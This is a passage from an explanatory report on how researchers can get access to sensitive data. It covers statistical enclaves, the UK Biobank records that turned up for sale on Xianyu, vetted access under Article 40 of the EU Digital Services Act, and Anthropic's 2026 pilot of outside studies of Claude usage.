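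Research datasets are especially easy to obtain through such orders because the company has already retrieved and cleaned the logs, so it can no longer object that doing so would be too expensive. When OpenAI resisted handing over the 20 million conversations, Wang asked why it had de-identified all of them if it never meant to produce them. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing them, as it did for its study of how people use ChatGPT. A company can reduce this risk by deleting each research dataset when the study ends, but only before anyone sues, because once it is sued it has a legal duty to keep whatever may be relevant.

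## Data enclaves: statistical agencies, OpenSAFELY and UK Biobank

The publishers' experts could search OpenAI's chat logs but could not take them away. Statistical agencies have long used enclaves in this way for tax, census and employment records, and their staff check every result before it leaves the enclave. UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 volunteers, built a similar platform without these checks. In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese shopping site were offering its participants' records.

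### One researcher's path through an enclave

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) first published the Five Safes in 2003, with only four items. In the version that ONS uses now:

- Safe people: researchers have training and accreditation.
- Safe projects: the research is ethical and has a clear public benefit.
- Safe settings: researchers can reach the data only through the agency's secure systems.
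- Safe data: the records are de-identified.
- Safe outputs: staff check all results to make sure they identify nobody.

No checklist can give data owners the "complete assurance" that ONS says these protocols provide, but each item can limit the damage when another fails. If de-identification misses a rare job title, for example, an output checker may still catch it.

Researchers can use confidential US government records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, a network of secure rooms, many of them at universities. According to the US Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, each researcher needs an approved project and a personal clearance called Special Sworn Status, which requires fingerprints, a background investigation and an oath of confidentiality. Michigan RDC's *Disclosure Prevention* notes that the oath is for life.

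Under the law behind the oath, published on GovInfo, anyone who wilfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The penalty applies only to people who know that the disclosure is prohibited, so it does little about honest mistakes, which output checking has to catch.

The economist analyses the records on the centre's computers and cannot download them. To take a table home, the economist must submit it for disclosure avoidance review (FSRDC, 2026). US law also prevents courts from using census reports as evidence without the consent of the person or business concerned. ChatGPT users did not have this protection in the New York Times case.

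A British economist would go through a similar process to use the ONS's Secure Research Service, but could work through an online portal. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* explains that three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider each project. ONS staff then check every output, whether a table, text or a full paper, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

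### How two safe tables can expose one person

Minimum group sizes can fail when someone subtracts one table from another, and statistical agencies have several ways to respond. Suppose the economist wants to publish two rows of figures about senior staff at a hospital group, and the second row leaves out a small clinic.

| Group | Staff | Claimed disability benefit | Average salary |
|---|---|---|---|
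| All sites | 38 | 12 | $91,000 |
| All sites except the clinic | 37 | 11 | $90,000 |

If the minimum group size is ten, both rows pass. But subtracting one from the other shows that the clinic has one senior employee and that this person claimed disability benefit. The averages also give away the salary:

38 × $91,000 − 37 × $90,000 = $128,000

Anyone who knows who runs the clinic now knows both facts. This is called differencing, and a checker can prevent it by applying the minimum to the difference in size between groups as well as to each group. The second row then fails, because it leaves out only one person. But the checker has to compare each new table with everything already released from the same records, including other researchers' work. A thousand published tables would mean comparing nearly 500,000 pairs.

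Rounding needs less memory. Rounded to the nearest five, the staff counts become 40 and 35 and both benefit counts become 10, so readers can't tell whether the clinic's employee made a claim. But someone who knows that the clinic has one senior employee can still calculate the salary as above, because only 38 and 37 fit the rounded counts. If the checker also rounds the averages to the nearest $1,000, the calculated salary could be wrong by as much as $37,500 in either direction.

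Totals need the same care, because readers can use an exact total to work out a number the researcher has hidden. In its oversight committee's report, UK Biobank (2026) tells researchers to round to a base of at least five, calculate totals from the rounded figures, and leave suppressed groups out of them. For websites where visitors can look up statistics, it sets a minimum of 100 participants per cell.

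An enclave that answers queries automatically can also cap their number or refuse any query that nearly repeats an earlier one. But two people working together can each submit one query of a revealing pair, so the limits have to cover all users together. Differential privacy avoids this tracking of individual queries but adds noise to every answer.

### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the records

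Unlike most enclaves, OpenSAFELY never lets its users see a patient's record. Ben Goldacre's group at the University of Oxford and colleagues elsewhere built it in 2020 to study covid-19 using patient records from England's family doctors (GPs). The records stay with TPP and EMIS, the two companies that already store them for GP practices.

A researcher writes code that defines which patients to include and what to measure, and tests it on dummy data, made-up records with the same structure as the real ones. The platform then runs the code on the real records inside the companies' data centres. Trained checkers review the resulting tables and charts before the researcher can take them away.

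OpenSAFELY also logs every run on a public website and publishes the code, though sometimes after a delay. A researcher who tried to single out a politician's records would leave evidence that anyone could find. Most enclaves keep logs, but usually only the operator can read them.

OpenSAFELY covers more than 50 million people, nearly everyone registered with a GP in England. Its first major study, by Williamson and colleagues in *Nature* in 2020, used the records of 17 million adults. Nobody appears to have reported a patient's record leaking through the system, though this is limited evidence because patients would struggle to detect a leak. Researchers never see the records, so they can't photograph or sell them, but they also can't look through them to find out why a result seems odd.

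### UK Biobank's years of downloads

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and from 2012 it let approved researchers download copies of de-identified data on the volunteers' health, habits and genes. Each institution signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, share it with no one and delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. By mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded data.

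This openness produced a lot of research. In their 2026 *BMJ* editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley count more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries and over 18,000 papers.

UK Biobank said it also followed the Five Safes, but it relied on a contract with security terms for the safe setting. For safe outputs, its staff reviewed researchers' publications, which does not address data files that researchers have posted elsewhere.

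Researchers posted such files by accident. Journals often ask scientists to publish their code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data with it to public sites such as GitHub. Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants in March that the charity had first found such a case in 2022. Rocher and Morley cite a *Guardian* investigation that found UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for over 400,000 participants.

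*The Guardian* also identified one participant's record from two facts. Collins replied that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the participant had volunteered the facts, and that UK Biobank had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. Rocher and Morley take the test as proof that the records are vulnerable. Their argument is stronger, because a former partner or employer may already know two such facts about someone. As with the Netflix data, the absence of known victims is weak evidence that nobody has tried to identify participants.

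### How the records reached a shopping site

UK Biobank opened its own analysis platform to researchers in 2021 and, from mid-2024, moved nearly all new work onto it. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher emailed to say that someone was selling participants' data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 seemingly relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records.

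The committee's report traces them to projects at Chinese hospitals:

| Hospital | What the listing offered or showed | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses | An unregistered postgraduate used a colleague's login |
| Tongji Hospital | An extract with some health outcomes | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |
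| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, and a screenshot with participants' ID codes | Unexplained; a dataset from the seller matched a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital |

The explanations come from the hospitals, and UK Biobank could not verify them independently. It still doesn't know what motivated the sellers.

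From August 2024 the platform blocked researchers from downloading the files that UK Biobank had supplied, but they could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results for papers. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the records and exported them as if they were results. The rules forbade this, but neither staff nor software inspected the files. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and UK Biobank's own monitoring did not detect the listings.

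UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked output checks. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until the checks were in place. It left hospital diagnoses and other health data on the platform while it developed an automated checking system.

Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that the data contained no names, addresses or phone numbers, and that the vendor did not believe anyone had bought from the three listings. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) records him adding that UK Biobank "cannot be entirely sure" what the data included, because the listings had been taken down. The assurance about sales is also weak, because Xianyu carried only the advertisements and sellers delivered goods through other channels, so Alibaba may not have seen every sale. A contractor working for UK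 Biobank did obtain the Tongji extract.

### What UK Biobank changed, and what it cost

UK Biobank banned the hospitals in the table that it had linked to the three listings, except Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital, which it was still investigating. On 23 April, at the government's request, it closed the platform to everyone and stopped analyses that were still running. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May. Over the summer, Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, promised a phased reopening from September and extended every project by six months. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in mid-November that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met its requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to hear about a staged reopening on 16 December.

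Researchers lost at least half a year because of a few people's misconduct. Some told UK Biobank they might miss thesis deadlines or milestones their funding depended on. When the platform reopens, researchers will at first be unable to download any results. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand until the automated system arrives in 2027. UK Biobank estimated that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The Wellcome Trust had already paid £20 million to set up the platform.

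The committee says that, with output checks in place, such an incident "should no longer be possible". That is optimistic, since a determined thief could still hide records in a chart file or photograph the screen. But a check would probably have stopped anyone from exporting whole tables as results. *Trust without safeguards*, an article published by BMJ Group, argues that enclaves should always separate access from release, because researchers are not experts in how results can reveal information about individuals. Another reason is that some users are dishonest, as the Xianyu listings show.

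Output checks can't protect data that researchers have already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change in 2024, and about 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted their copies. UK Biobank now plans audits but, like Facebook with Kogan and SCL, it can't confirm that every copy is gone. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that oversight should continue after a researcher gets access.

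In July 2026 the government published new guidance on genomic data. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), it centres on the Five Safes. UK Biobank's experience suggests that adopting the Five Safes achieves little unless someone also specifies what counts as a safe setting or a safe output.

Few participants have left. UK Biobank set out to contact about 425,000 people, and 158 of them had confirmed by 22 May that they were withdrawing. Rocher and Morley warn that public reactions can be much stronger, as when 1.5 million people opted out of wider use of their records before England abandoned a planned GP database in 2016. An AI company shouldn't expect its users to be as patient as UK Biobank's participants, because the participants had volunteered for research and most chatbot users have not.

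Enclaves are slow and selective even when nothing goes wrong. ONS advises applicants to allow time for the owners of some datasets to approve their requests. The US centres generally admit only people who have lived in the country for three of the past five years. This rule makes some sense because criminal penalties work best on people the courts can reach, but it excludes most of the world's researchers. UK Biobank accepted researchers from abroad, but had few sanctions beyond a ban when some broke the contract. An AI company that admitted only US residents would have fewer people able to judge how its model handles conversations in Hausa or Bengali.

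### What carries over to chat logs

Meta already uses an enclave for its Content Library, and EU law can require one for platform data, so an AI company would have precedents to follow. It could also use the same safeguards against borrowed logins. At least two of the three Xianyu cases reportedly involved someone using a colleague's account, much as students had used a lecturer's login for myPersonality. A code sent to the researcher's phone stops a stranger with a stolen password, but it doesn't prevent the researcher from sharing the code with a colleague.

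The same rules for tables apply to chatbot transcripts, except that the minimum group size has to count people rather than conversations. One person can hold 200 conversations with a chatbot, so a group of 50 conversations may describe a single user.

Free text is much harder to protect than coded data. UK Biobank withholds unedited free text and rare occupations because they could identify people, and OpenSAFELY relies on coded records. Chat logs are mostly free text, so the record of these systems provides little evidence of how safely an enclave could handle transcripts.

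A checker can apply a rounding rule to a table in minutes, but if a paper quotes forty users, the checker has to consider who might recognise each quotation and whether the same words appear elsewhere. A web search can identify the author of a quotation even when it contains no personal details, as it could for the journalists in WildChat. Researchers can paraphrase instead, but then readers can't judge the evidence themselves.

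Trained models are another output that is hard to make safe for release. The oversight committee warns that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. A researcher who trains a classifier on transcripts and takes it out of the enclave might also take out fragments of conversations, and no rounding rule applies to a model's weights.

The OpenSAFELY approach would avoid some of these problems. A researcher could write a program to detect bad medical advice, for example, test it on invented chats, and have the company run it on real ones. But invented chats poorly imitate real users' slang, typing errors and half-explained problems, and a researcher who can't read any transcripts can't tell how often the program is wrong. One compromise is to let the researcher read a small random sample inside an enclave to measure the error rate, then have the program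 run on the remaining transcripts without the researcher seeing them.

An AI company also has a conflict of interest that a statistical agency mostly lacks. ONS staff check that outputs protect confidentiality and fit the project's aims. A company with the same power over a study of its own model's failures could block an embarrassing result by claiming it fell outside the agreed aims. It would be safer to limit the company's staff to checking confidentiality, or to have an independent body do the checking.

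Researchers also create a risk when they use AI to read the data. Someone sorting 10,000 transcripts will want a language model's help, and pasting them into a commercial chatbot sends them to another company. PhysioNet, a medical data repository run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shares de-identified hospital notes with researchers who complete training and agree not to pass the data on. In 2023 it told them that this ban covers sending the notes to online services such as ChatGPT, and pointed them to business cloud services that could be set up so that the provider's staff would not review what they entered.

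PhysioNet's users download the notes, so it cannot see what they paste into outside models. An enclave can block internet access, but it then has to provide a good model inside, or researchers will be tempted to smuggle text out. An AI company could easily provide its own model, and this would not expose the transcripts to anyone new because the company already holds them. Researchers would then be relying on the company's model to evaluate one of its own products, and would still need to read some transcripts to check its verdicts.

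## The EU Digital Services Act: access for vetted researchers

A company that runs its own enclave decides who may enter it and what they may study. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, takes both decisions away from the largest companies. Under Article 40, a public authority chooses the researchers and the form of access, and the company must supply the data. Researchers have been able to request internal data since late October 2025, but by mid-September 2026 none appeared to have received any. In August 2026 the EU placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier, which Article 40 applies to, but it is not yet clear whether researchers will be able to request ChatGPT conversations.

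The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services as "very large" online platforms or search engines. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

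### Public data and internal data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on a service, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the company. Those at non-profit groups can qualify as well as those at universities, but all must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Meta meets its duty to provide this access through its Content Library.

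Paragraph 4 covers data that outsiders can't see. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples such as records of what individual users saw and clicked, the data behind personalised recommendations, tests of new features, and archives of moderated content. Only researchers vetted by a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, can get this kind of data. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the final decision. For most of the large companies, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

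### A failed request to TikTok

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe what happened to their own request, which was one of the first. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether hidden influencer marketing and live streams on TikTok had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's portal opened. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not deliver reliably, and for internal data such as content that users had reported.

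Researchers can request data only to understand a systemic risk or judge what the company is doing about it. The Dutch team's question fitted well, because elections are on the Act's list of systemic risks and the Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. The same condition would limit research on AI. A study of whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders would fit, but a study of how accountants use it probably wouldn't, even if it were useful.

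Applicants must also belong to a university or another non-profit research organisation, inside or outside the EU. They must declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and name their funders and the amounts. They must explain why they need each kind of data, for how long, and why they can't get it elsewhere. They must also show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

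The team sent its application to the Dutch coordinator, whose assessment was only advisory. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven criteria. The researchers had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages. They had also written too little about their independence, their security, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

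The security failure is more informative than the language mistake, which was trivial, because the team had used the same security standards in successful grant applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi don't blame the regulator. They now see an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also admit that they applied too early. The Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, the same month it rejected their application.

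When a coordinator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" stating which data to provide, in what form, and when access starts and ends. It also publishes a summary on the portal so the public can see what data researchers are getting.

### The two grounds for objecting

The company then has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, which reproduces the article, lists only two permitted grounds for doing so.

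A company can object that it doesn't have access to the data. The coordinator then checks whether the company has supported this claim and whether the lack of access is permanent or temporary. Valid reasons could include encryption or the data never having existed. An AI company that deletes chats after 30 days could truthfully say that it no longer has last year's. Companies can therefore limit what researchers can get by keeping less data. Deletion usually protects users too, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a company was evading requests or following good practice.

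The company can also object that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The coordinator considers the evidence for the vulnerability, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the planned form of access would prevent it. For example, spammers could do real damage with the rules a platform uses to detect spam, but they are unlikely to get those rules if three named researchers read them inside an enclave and publish only error rates.

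A company that invokes either ground must propose at least one other way of giving access. The regulation's preamble adds that commercial considerations are a reason to change the form of access, but not to refuse it automatically.

User privacy, which Facebook often gave as its reason for withholding data, is not one of the two grounds. A company could argue that private messages are "confidential information", but the coordinator would decide whether they are.

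### How long a dispute can last

If the company disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation. The time limits for a request that a company contests at every stage are:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Company asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
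| Both sides agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

That is 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, and the coordinator can extend the first step if it gives reasons. The company pays for the mediation, and the coordinator can decline to take part. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's last decision stands, so a company that refuses to compromise gains little from mediation except delay.

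Court challenges could take much longer. A company can sue at any stage, and Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, suggests that a company may have to appeal as soon as the request arrives if it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The coordinator protects trade secrets and user privacy mainly by choosing how researchers access the data. It can let them keep a copy on their own systems, or require them to work in an enclave run by the company or a third party. Companies can suggest a form of access for each kind of data, but the coordinator doesn't have to accept it.

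Researchers who want personal data must name a legal basis for using it under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and show that they have assessed the risks to the people whose data it is. Under the European Commission's regulation, an approved request is a legal obligation for the company, so it can hand over the data without asking users for consent. This largely settles the kind of argument over European law that delayed Social Science One, but the regulation gives users no way to opt out.

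Coordinators look at an applicant's encryption, access controls, backups, staff training, and plans for destroying the data and responding to a breach. According to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, applicants also need to follow ISO 27001 and 27002, two international standards for information security. A small department would struggle to do this without help from its university.

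If the coordinator requires an enclave, its operator must document that each researcher has a personal login, sees only the approved data and leaves identifiable logs. The operator must also provide enough computing power and minimise the risk of unauthorised copying or removal of data. The regulation does not specifically require output checking, but coordinators can add it as a condition, and the thefts from UK Biobank are a good reason to do so.

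Companies may not add their own rules on storing or deleting the data, or limit standard analysis tools in ways that hinder the research, unless the coordinator included these restrictions in the request. This stops companies from imposing terms that make a study impractical, but it could also weaken privacy. Meta can remove a post from its Content Library after the user deletes it, but under paragraph 4, a company could not require researchers to delete their copy unless the coordinator had included that condition.

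### Forty-nine applications and no data

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports a Commission official's view that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start. On 16 September, Weller told the audience in Hamburg that coordinators had still not approved any applications.

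Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) contradict this in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writing that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. But AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request, filed in the week the rules took effect. The group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook the request for an approval.

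No vetted researcher seems to have received any data, so the absence of leaks so far is not evidence that the safeguards work.

Part of the delay comes from the workload of Ireland's regulator, which handles requests to most of the large companies. Weller also described coordinators asking applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. Researchers often don't know what data to ask for. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but the catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and Weller called the existing ones superficial. The publishers suing OpenAI say they had a similar problem because they learned too late that the company had already assembled 78 million conversations.

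Platforms had opposed strong access rules, arguing that their data were sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data. Their concern still has some basis, because careless and dishonest academics have both exposed Facebook data. However, Aleksandr Kogan would have had trouble passing the vetting's test of commercial independence, because SCL was paying for his project. The vetting would do less to prevent mistakes by honest researchers.

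### Enforcement over public data

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. About €40 million of this was for failures under Article 40(12), and the rest was for X's paid verification badges and its archive of adverts. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts. The Commission found that X had defined eligibility too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, set low limits on how much data researchers could collect, and banned them from collecting public data themselves. It did not find a breach over how long access lasted.

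Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that companies may not set prices that restrict research, reject people because of their location or affiliation, or use their terms to ban scraping, the automated copying of public pages. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which should help applicants under paragraph 4 too. It gave X until mid-April 2026 to submit a plan to fix the problems.

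Meta and TikTok face similar accusations. In October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that both companies had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data and often left them with partial or unreliable results. The companies can contest the findings before the Commission rules, or offer binding commitments, as the shopping site AliExpress did in its case. When the Commission summarised its enforcement on researcher access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was X's.

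All of this concerns data the public can already see. The Commission has had little chance to enforce paragraph 4, because a coordinator must approve a request before a company can refuse it.

### The American bill

The closest American proposal, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, never became law. Nathaniel Persily, a co-founder of Social Science One, drafted a forerunner in 2021, and senators from both parties introduced the bill in 2022 and again in 2023. Researchers would have sent proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder. Social media companies would have had to supply data for the projects it approved, under privacy and security safeguards. The foundation already reviews research proposals, so it might have judged a study's merit better than a media regulator can, and academics would have found its process more familiar. The 2023 bill expired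 in January 2025 without a floor vote.

### What Article 40 could reach in ChatGPT

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the only standalone chatbot the Commission has designated. Google's AI Overviews are also covered because they are part of Google Search, which was designated earlier. The Commission has not designated Anthropic's Claude, so Article 40 gives researchers no right to its transcripts.

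ChatGPT qualified because of its search feature, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that many more people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that the designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions. Nobody has yet settled whether researchers could request conversations that don't use search.

The Commission set a precedent for the narrow reading when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. A chat that doesn't use the web looks more like a private message than a search. The best argument for a broader reading is that the Act requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems" as well as from the service itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system. The Act's list of risks also includes harm to minors and to mental well-being, and a chatbot seems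 at least as likely to cause such harm in a long private conversation as in a web search.

Researchers probably have the strongest claim to exchanges in which ChatGPT searched the web, since these are its equivalent of a search log and a results page. But a search may come in the middle of a long conversation about someone's illness, and a researcher who sees only that exchange may not understand why the person asked. Whether researchers can also obtain chats without a search depends on how the Commission or the courts interpret "related systems". Logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seem even harder to obtain because Codex has less to do with search.

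Paragraph 12 will add little access to transcripts, because almost all conversations are private. Researchers might be able to use it to collect chats that users have shared through public links, but this would raise the same privacy problems as when search engines indexed shared chats.

If a coordinator approved a request for conversations, OpenAI could reasonably object to parts of it on security grounds. Some transcripts contain methods that defeat ChatGPT's safeguards, and copies on a university's computers would give attackers another place to steal them from. An enclave would reduce that risk. The vetting rules protect users' unpublished ideas less well. Applicants must declare relevant commercial interests, but the regulation doesn't specifically require them to declare academic rivalries with the people whose chats they will read. A mathematician with no business interests could pass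 the vetting and then read another mathematician's draft proof.

OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on researchers' applications. If researchers apply in early January 2027 and the regulator takes all the time it is allowed, OpenAI will receive its first request around the end of April. If OpenAI contests every step short of going to court, the dispute could last until early September.

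## Anthropic's 2026 pilot: outside studies without raw conversations

In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily let three outside groups study how people use Claude, although Article 40 gives researchers no right to Claude's transcripts. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers, and no outsider read a conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), published on 26 August, announced early results and released the data the groups had received. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Auditors tried to identify users from the results and failed. The main drawback was that the researchers could not check whether Claude had understood the conversations correctly.

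### How Anthropic Insights works

The pilot used Anthropic Insights, a tool Anthropic's staff already used under the name Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's process, which the pilot largely kept. Suppose a nurse at a small clinic asks Claude to help her word a complaint about her manager.

1. Answer. Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it. For an open question, such as what task the user is working on, it writes at most two sentences and leaves out names and places. The nurse's conversation might become "The user asked for help wording a complaint about a manager."
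2. Group. Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then picks a set number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its answers, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. Drop. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one heavy user can't form a group alone.
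4. Describe. Claude reads a sample of answers from the group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a short name and description that distinguish the two. The nurse's group might be called "Draft workplace complaints and grievance letters".
5. Check. Claude rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and the tool removes those that score 1 or 2. A description that identifies a person scores 1, and one that identifies a particular company scores 2. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Anthropic accepts.

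Multiple-choice questions are simpler, because the tool only has to count the answers.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of Claude's answers and none of the group descriptions. The tool's own privacy checker produced these scores, so the test would miss any kind of clue the checker doesn't recognise. In a separate test on 1,237 descriptions, the checker was right 98% of the time. However, the team had made the unsafe descriptions by adding invented private details to safe ones, and real leaks may be subtler.

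The system has no epsilon because Tamkin and colleagues found differential privacy difficult to apply to written descriptions. It relies instead on several imperfect safeguards, each of which may catch what another misses. The grouping step should still stop an attack like Li's on the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts, because a project that only one scientist describes can't form its own group.

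### From proposal to published data

Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab wanted to know what work people bring to Claude and where the collaboration breaks down. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wanted to estimate how much time coding agents save.

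Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes each stage of the pilot. The partnerships began in February 2026, when Anthropic gave the groups a guide to what the tool could do. Each group proposed a study and a set of questions, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped adapt the questions so the tool could run them. The team also assessed legal risk, but says it did not steer the studies towards findings that would flatter the company.

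Anthropic then ran the questions on WildChat. Those conversations are public, so the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the text. They could revise their questions one last time before Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them.

For the full runs, Anthropic drew a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations for each group, all from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on the Claude.ai website, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR's sample included sessions from before and after the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage.

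Anthropic included only users on its Free, Pro and Max plans. It left out Team and Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through its API, the interface for other companies' software. This protected much confidential business work, but it also left the studies with little evidence of how large employers use Claude. The Claude Code sample was even narrower. It covered only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and programmers with secrets to protect are probably less likely to agree.

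Users did not consent specifically to these studies. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the company may share aggregate insights with outside audiences, and does not mention a way to opt out.

Anthropic staff read every group description before releasing it. The researchers then had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first draft. Stanford's full write-up, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was available when Anthropic announced the pilot in August, but the other two research teams were still working on theirs.

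### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic edited or removed a small share of the groups that came from open questions:

| Partner | Groups edited or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These groups described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic shared most descriptions of what people had tried to misuse Claude for, because it thinks the public should know. It told the researchers which groups it had changed and why.

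This limit is sensible for published data, but it left safety researchers unable to study the conversations that interest them most. An enclave could let a few vetted people read the descriptions without publishing them.

The Oxford figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely. It strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Shao and colleagues describe the withholding differently, writing that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies and that all their statistics cover the rest. If so, their results would understate misuse. Their own numbers fit Anthropic's account better. Removing 4.28% of 250,000 conversations would leave about 239,000, but the paper counts 249,834. Anthropic could have started with a larger sample, but it seems more likely to have withheld descriptions of some conversations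 while keeping those conversations in the overall counts.

Misuse found in a study could also prompt Anthropic to look for the accounts involved, although the researchers can't see them. Anthropic passes the grouped results to its Safeguards team, which enforces the company's rules. A separate safety version of the tool has no minimum group size, and authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts.

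### Freedom to publish

The agreements let Anthropic review the research on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the researchers could publish what they liked, including findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company asked for some corrections to how the drafts described its tool.

Stanford's paper reports friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. Claude's own limits or errors were the main source in 38.6% of these conversations, and poor communication on both sides accounted for another 42%. The agreement evidently did not prevent Stanford from publishing unflattering results, but these are mild and show little about whether it would allow harsher criticism.

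"Confidential information" is the vaguest of the four grounds. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that wants to protect a trade secret has to persuade a regulator, whereas in the pilot no outside body would have settled a dispute. There is no sign that Anthropic misused this power.

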